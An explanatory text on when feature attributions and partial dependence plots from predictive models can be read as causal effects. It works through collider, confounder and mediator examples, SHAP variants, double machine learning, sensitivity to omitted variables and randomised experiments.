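A mediator is a step between a cause and an outcome. For example, a reminder may prevent default by getting a borrower to make the next payment on time. If reminders work only in this way, and the model also receives that payment as an input, its prediction won't change when reminders are varied and the other inputs are held fixed. This is correct, because a reminder makes no difference between two people who both paid. The modeller has to leave the mediator out of the inputs to see the whole effect of reminders.

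A collider is a common effect of two causes, and including one can create an effect out of nothing. Suppose that reminders do not work at all and that staff send them to a random half of borrowers. Half of all borrowers are in money trouble, and they default 20% of the time, compared with 4% for the rest. Borrowers phone the lender if they have had a reminder or are in trouble:

reminder → phone call ← money trouble → default

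Half of the callers with a reminder are in trouble, so 12% of them default. Callers without a reminder must all be in trouble, so 20% of them default. A model with phone calls as an input therefore predicts a risk 8 points lower for callers with reminders. Without that input, the difference disappears, because 12% of borrowers default with or without a reminder.

Finally, the outcome may cause the input. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) gives the example of a teacher who uses grades to estimate how long students studied. The coefficient on grades is positive and useful, but giving a student a few extra points does not change how long that student studied.

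All four kinds of input can improve predictions, so a modeller who chooses inputs by accuracy will tend to keep them.

### The Table 2 fallacy

Medical papers often describe their participants in Table 1 and list the coefficients of a regression in Table 2. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, warn against reading all the coefficients in such a table as the same kind of effect. Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. In their diagram, age affects smoking, both affect the chance of infection, and all three affect stroke. A regression of stroke on the three inputs then gives:

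- for HIV, the total effect of infection
- for smoking, only the part of its effect that does not go through HIV
- for age, only the part that goes through neither smoking nor HIV

A reader who compares the coefficients to see whether smoking matters more than HIV is comparing part of smoking's effect with all of HIV's effect.

If something unmeasured, such as stress, affects both smoking and stroke, the coefficient on smoking includes some of the effect of stress. The coefficient on age is also wrong, because the model adjusts for smoking, which is a collider on the path age → smoking ← stress → stroke. The coefficient on HIV is still correct, because stress affects infection only through smoking, which is in the model.

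In an invented example, HIV adds 0.5 to a stroke risk score, each unit of smoking adds 0.1, each unit of age adds 0.2 and each unit of stress adds 1. Smoking equals age + stress + chance, where the three are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A regression without stress gives the correct 0.5 for HIV, but wrongly gives 0.6 for smoking and −0.3 for age. Age seems to protect against stroke because, among people who smoke the same amount, older people tend to be less stressed.

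The same mistake is possible with interactions. If HIV raises the risk more among smokers than among non-smokers, the reason could be stress rather than smoking, and then giving up smoking would not reduce the effect of HIV.

Westreich and Greenland suggest labelling effects as direct or total, and fitting separate models for the total effects of other inputs. *Reflection on modern methods* also says that estimating the effect of a different exposure generally requires a different model. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers, is stricter and says the other coefficients are not worth reporting.

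One model is enough for a direction check, because every row of the lender's table tests how that model responds. To read the rows as causal effects, the lender needs a separate causal diagram for each row and possibly a separate model.

### A subscription model with known effects

In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including SHAP co-creator Scott Lundberg, simulated 10,000 customers who either renew a subscription or let it lapse. They trained a boosted-tree model on eight inputs and compared its SHAP dependence plots with the true effects they had built into the simulation. The inputs did not include how much a customer needs the product or how many bugs the customer ran into, both of which affect renewal.

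| Input | Direction in the SHAP plot | True effect on renewal | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | Falls | Small rise | Sales staff offer larger discounts to customers who need the product less |
| Bugs reported | Rises | None | Customers who need the product use it more and report more bugs |
| Advertising per customer | Rises | None | It reflects usage and time since the last upgrade, which do matter |
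| Sales calls | Rises too little | Rises | The model also has "interactions", a result of sales calls |
| Regional economy | Rises | Rises | No difference: it is unrelated to the other inputs and to the missing ones |

The discount has the wrong sign because its effect on renewal is much smaller than that of customer need, which it stands in for. In the simulation's formulas, a discount that is 5 percentage points larger adds about 0.02 to the log-odds of renewal. A customer whose need is one unit higher gets a discount about 5 points smaller on average, but has log-odds 1.26 higher.

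In the simulation, a sales call adds 0.035 to the log-odds directly, 0.105 through the interaction it leads to and about 0.126 by increasing the customer's need. A model that holds interactions fixed misses the 0.105. When Dillon and colleagues retrained the model with sales calls as the only input, its curve came closer to the true effect. This worked because the simulation assigns sales calls at random. Real sales staff don't choose whom to call at random, so dropping every other input would probably confound the estimate.

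These wrong signs don't matter to a finance team that only wants to forecast renewals, because customers who report more bugs really do renew more often. They matter when another team uses the same plots to decide what to change. The bug result would at least make people suspicious, but a marketing department expects advertising to increase renewals, so checking that result against a table of expected directions would not have caught the error.

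### What double machine learning can recover

Advertising has no effect in the simulation, and the data include everything that confounds it. Dillon and colleagues could therefore estimate its effect with double machine learning, a method that removes what the confounders explain:

1. Train a model to predict advertising from the possible confounders, and subtract its prediction from the real figure.
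2. Train a second model to predict renewal from the same confounders, and subtract again.
3. Fit a line that predicts the second remainder from the first.

The slope of the line is

Σ (advertising remainder × renewal remainder) / Σ (advertising remainder)²

and it estimates the average effect of one more unit of advertising. If a customer's usage and last upgrade suggest spending of 0.60 and the company spent 0.63, the advertising remainder is 0.03. If advertising works, customers with positive remainders should renew more often than the second model predicts.

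The method correctly found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). However, a high p-value doesn't prove that an effect is zero, and the method needs some variation in spending that the confounders can't explain. This simulation has little such variation. Once usage and the last upgrade are known, spending varies only because the simulation multiplies usage by a random factor between 0.90 and 0.99.

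Double machine learning estimated that discounts have a large negative effect on renewals, although the true effect is positive. Customers' need for the product affects both discounts and renewals, but nobody measured it, so its influence remains in the residuals of both. Double machine learning is more sophisticated than the SHAP plot, but it used the same columns and so couldn't account for need either.

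Dillon and colleagues advise that controlling for an input is generally safer when it is unclear whether to do so, because controlling tends to hide or split real effects, while failing to control tends to produce false ones. This is reasonable for confounders and mediators but wrong for colliders, as the phone calls show.

### When a partial dependence plot shows a causal effect

Zhao and Hastie begin with a coincidence. The partial dependence plot has the same formula as the back-door adjustment, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating causal effects from records. If v is a value of the input X, and C stands for the other inputs, the two are

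PDP(v) = (1/n) × [f(v, c₁) + f(v, c₂) + … + f(v, cₙ)]

E[Y | do(X = v)] = Σ over all c of E[Y | X = v, C = c] × P(C = c)

The left side of the second line is the average outcome if somebody set X to v in every case. On the right, E[Y | X = v, C = c] is the average outcome among cases with those values, which a good model's f(v, c) estimates. Averaging f over the cases gives each c the weight P(C = c), so the two lines match.

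For the reminders, an accurate model predicts the four default rates in the table. The PDP averages them over all borrowers:

- with reminders: 0.4 × 18% + 0.6 × 4% = 9.6%
- without reminders: 0.4 × 24% + 0.6 × 6% = 13.2%

If late-payment history is the only confounder, texting everyone instead of no one would cut defaults by 3.6 percentage points. But the average predicted default rate is 14% among people who were actually texted and 9% among those who weren't, so comparing these averages would make texting appear to increase defaults.

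The formulas always match, but the PDP is a causal effect only under four conditions.

**The other inputs block every back-door path.** A back-door path connects X to the outcome and starts with an arrow pointing into X, as in reminder ← late-payment history → default. Including the history blocks this path. A collider blocks a path until the modeller includes it. In one of Zhao and Hastie's diagrams, X4 is a confounder on one path and a collider on another, so including it blocks the first path but opens the second. The modeller then needs another input to block the second path.

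**X affects none of the other inputs.** Otherwise the plot leaves out whatever X does through them.

**The records cover the combinations that the average uses.** If staff had sent reminders to everyone with a late payment, no one could have observed the 24%, and the model's figure would be an extrapolation.

**The model is accurate for those combinations.** Good average accuracy on held-back cases is not enough if some of the combinations are rare.

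Zhao and Hastie apply this to house prices and air pollution in 506 areas of Boston. They trained a random forest and two other tree-based models, and the PDPs suggest that prices hardly respond to nitrogen oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then drop. To read this causally, they assume that pollution affects none of the other inputs and that those inputs block all confounding. They call such assumptions subjective and say the drop may still come from confounding. The first assumption is also open to doubt, because one of the inputs is the share of lower-class residents, and pollution may change that share if people who can afford to leave do so.

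When X does affect other inputs, a PDP can have a different sign from the total effect. In the loan model, the coefficients are −0.02 for income and +0.03 for debt. Suppose each extra thousand of income leads people to borrow 0.8 thousand more. The PDP for income has a slope of −0.02, but a raise of one thousand would change the predicted log-odds by −0.02 + 0.8 × 0.03 = +0.004. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that a PDP shows only the direct effect on the model's output. It proposes a total dependence plot, in which the other inputs respond according to a causal model. Both plots describe predictions, so a lender who wants to know about real defaults still needs the conditions above.

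### How well attribution scores recover known effects

Researchers often ignore these conditions. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42% treated the scores as facts about the data rather than the model, and another 15% used ambiguous language.

In 100 simulated datasets, the inputs were unrelated to each other and the outcome followed a linear rule without noise, which is about as easy as such a task gets. The models were 82% to 99% accurate, but with more than 20 inputs, SHAP scores generally had the right sign less than half the time, and LIME scores about half the time.

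The SHAP result is less alarming than it looks, because SHAP scores compare a case with the average. With a linear rule like this one, about half of the scores have the "wrong" sign even if the model is perfect. Ragodos and colleagues point this out and test a correction, which divides each score by the input's difference from its average. In a simulation of 5,000 loan applicants, the correction greatly improved the signs for credit score and the ranking of the inputs.

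The corrected signs for being married and for having a cosigner became less accurate, and some signs were still wrong for a neural network with an AUC of 0.99. When being married made a cosigner more likely, SHAP and LIME gave marriage the right sign very rarely or never. The true coefficient on marriage was 0.1, compared with 5 for credit score, so the network could predict well without learning it. A model's direction is probably least trustworthy as a fact about the data for weak inputs that are related to other inputs.

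*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated data with related inputs. In one simulation, smoking and stress caused both lung cancer and coffee drinking, and coffee had no effect on cancer. A standard version of SHAP still gave coffee a score of 1.95, compared with 3.24 for smoking. In another, a higher diet score raised heart risk, but only by raising body mass index, which was also an input. The reference score for diet was +0.55, and two standard versions gave −0.55 and −0.19. Diet has no effect when body mass index is held fixed, so even a perfect model would not have recovered the reference score.

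Ragodos and colleagues conclude that such scores are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for testing them. That seems right, and their tests mostly address the easy part of the problem. They compare scores with relationships in the data, which they note are causal only under further assumptions. None of the corrections they tried would fix the wrong sign on discounts in the subscription data.

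### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

If nobody measured a confounder, an analyst can still estimate how strong it would have to be to overturn a result. Economists often use Emily Oster's method, in which δ compares how strongly the input is tied to unmeasured factors with how strongly it is tied to measured ones. They report the δ at which the estimated effect would be zero, and usually call the result robust if that δ is larger than 1.

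*The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* (Masten and Poirier, 2023) shows that judging robustness by the δ needed to make an estimate zero can badly mislead anyone who cares about its sign. In the paper's example, from a study of social capital and the rise of the Nazi party, the estimated effect is positive. Making it zero takes a δ of −32, which suggests the result is extremely robust, but a δ of only 0.586 is enough to make it negative.

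The effect can become negative at a smaller δ than it takes to reach zero, because it does not have to change smoothly as δ grows. For instance, 1/(1 − δ) is 1 when δ is zero, grows without limit as δ approaches 1, and is negative beyond that, so it changes sign without ever equaling zero. In Oster's method, the effect is a solution to a cubic equation that can have up to three solutions for the same δ, so a negative solution can appear while the positive one still exists.

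Masten and Poirier prove that under Oster's assumptions a δ of 1 or less is always enough to allow the opposite sign, so no sign is robust by the usual cut-off. An analyst can sometimes restore robustness by assuming a limit on the size of the bias, but has to defend that limit. In the Nazi party example, the two figures were still far apart under a substantial limit.

With some methods, the point at which weaker assumptions allow a zero effect is also the point at which they allow the sign to change. This happens when the possible effects form an unbroken range that only widens as the assumptions weaken, because the range must reach zero before it includes effects of the opposite sign. For a direction check, the analyst should report the point where the sign can change.

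### Causal versions of the Shapley value

Several versions of SHAP's switching procedure account for how the inputs affect one another. Causal Shapley values let the inputs that have not yet switched respond to those that have, as they would in the world. Asymmetric Shapley values average only over the orders in which causes switch before their effects.

The loan model shows the differences most clearly. Suppose each extra thousand of income causes exactly 0.8 thousand of extra debt. An applicant whose income is 10 thousand above average then has debt 8 thousand above average. Income contributes −0.20 to the log-odds and debt contributes +0.24, for a total of +0.04.

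| Version | Score for income | Score for debt |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | −0.20 | +0.24 |
| Conditional SHAP | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Causal Shapley values | −0.08 | +0.12 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | +0.04 | 0 |

Each of the four rows adds up to +0.04, but the sign for income depends on the version. The interventional version separates the direct contributions. The asymmetric version assigns income its full effect, including the effect of the extra debt it leads to. Causal Shapley values average over two orders. If income changes first, debt changes with it, and income is assigned +0.04. If debt changes first, income stays the same, and when income changes later it is assigned only its direct contribution of −0.20.

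These versions still describe the model's output. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, are after something else, namely which inputs are informative about the outcome itself. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Blood glucose is

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 or 0, 15% of patients have it, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. The best possible prediction works out as

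log-odds of diabetes = −1.73 + 0.4 × (glucose − 0.4 × carbohydrates − 105)

A patient with a glucose level of 135 has a 66% probability of diabetes after eating 60 units of carbohydrate at breakfast, but only 7% after eating 80, because the larger breakfast explains more of the glucose. The model therefore correctly subtracts the effect of carbohydrates from the glucose level, using them as a suppressor variable. But a SHAP plot then shows negative scores for high carbohydrate values, which looks like evidence that a big breakfast prevents diabetes.

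Glucose is a collider here, a common effect of breakfast and diabetes. The cc-Shapley value avoids the false association by changing how the other inputs enter the calculation. For a set S of other inputs, the usual conditional version measures how much learning Xⱼ changes the expected outcome among cases with the observed values of S. The new version supposes that somebody had set S to those values:

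E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

It then averages over the possible sets S with the usual Shapley weights. If someone intervenes to set a patient's glucose, its value no longer gives any information about diabetes or breakfast, so carbohydrates score zero and glucose keeps a positive score.

In a second simulated example, the ordinary Shapley value has a more harmful error. Body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, and the model also receives blood glucose and average blood sugar, which both depend on diabetes and body mass index. A high body mass index is associated with more diabetes on its own, but with less once the two blood measurements are known. The ordinary Shapley value combines these associations, and it comes out negative because the negative ones outweigh the positive one. The cc-Shapley value is positive, as a doctor would expect.

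On the breakfast data, causal Shapley values still give carbohydrates a negative score, which Martin and Haufe call false. The score is wrong about how carbohydrates affect diabetes, but as with other suppressor variables, it correctly describes how the model responds to them. cc-Shapley values therefore can't replace a check of the model's direction.

A cc-Shapley value also isn't the effect of changing an input. Glucose gets a high score because diabetes raises it, but lowering a patient's glucose would not undo the diagnosis. Another version, do-Shapley, measures effects on the outcome and gives both glucose and carbohydrates a score of zero. In addition, cc-Shapley values don't generally add up to the prediction, and computing them requires two fitted models for every input and every set of other inputs.

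### Where the diagram comes from

All of these methods need a causal diagram, which can't be derived from the trained model. Suppose x and y have bell-shaped distributions, each with a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.5. The data could come from y = 0.5x + noise or from x = 0.5y + noise. Both produce the same records and therefore the same model, which predicts an extra 0.5 of y for each unit of x. But raising x by 1 raises y by 0.5 in the first case and has no effect on y in the second.

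*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that rejects all women and checks credit scores only for men. Alice, who has bad credit, is turned down. SHAP tends to attribute the rejection about equally to her sex and her credit, although the bank never checked her credit. The prediction function doesn't show which factor caused the rejection, because a bank that checked credit first and sex second would approve the same people. The paper's method identifies Alice's sex as the cause, but it requires a full causal model of how the bank decides.

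Ng and colleagues try to learn the diagram from data, using a program that starts with links between all the inputs and removes those between inputs that are unrelated once others are known. It recovered the right diagram for coffee and cancer, and their causal version of SHAP then gave coffee a score of zero. But they assume that no hidden variable affects the data, which is false for discounts in the subscription example. On two medical datasets where the true effects are unknown, they tested whether adding the highest-scoring inputs first gave good predictions. Their method did about as well as the best alternative, but a useful proxy would score as well on this test as a cause.

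Martin and Haufe also learned diagrams from data in one set of simulations, where the relationships were linear and the noise did not follow a bell curve. But they write that finding a valid diagram often takes expert knowledge.

Such methods move the difficulty from the scores to the diagram, which helps because people can argue about a diagram. A sales manager, for example, can point out that an arrow from "need for the product" to "discount" is missing. *Reflection on modern methods* notes that data can also contradict a diagram. If a diagram shows no effect of coffee on cancer, for instance, the two should be unrelated among people who smoke equally and are equally stressed. If they are related, the diagram is wrong or incomplete.

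### What an experiment adds

Random assignment prevents anything else from influencing an input, including causes nobody has thought of. If the subscription company assigns discounts at random, a customer's need for the product can't influence whether they get one, so comparing renewal rates with and without the discount is enough to estimate its effect.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Going from no discount to half price, the widest range in the simulation, adds 0.175 to the log-odds. If 30% of customers renew at full price, about 34% would renew at half price. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the company would need roughly 2,400 customers in each group. It would learn that discounts raise renewals, contrary to the model, but lose money, since 34 customers at half price bring in less than 30 at full price.

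Sometimes a company can't randomise the input itself but can do something close to it. Dillon and colleagues mention random nudges, such as emailing a random group of customers about a new feature and using the email to estimate the feature's effect. A company can also introduce a change to different groups at different times, or compare customers just above and just below a cut-off for special treatment. Each design relies on its own assumptions. For instance, the email must affect renewal only by getting people to use the feature.

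Experimental records can also improve the predictive model. If you train it only on customers whose discounts came from the lottery, and leave out any inputs that discounts affect, its partial dependence plot for discounts estimates their causal effect. The plot for bugs reported would still be as misleading as before, because nobody assigned bug reports at random.

The finance team should keep the original forecasting model, in which larger discounts go with fewer renewals, as long as sales staff choose who gets a discount. If the company starts offering discounts by a different rule because of the experiment, a large discount will no longer indicate a reluctant customer, and the finance team will also need a new model.
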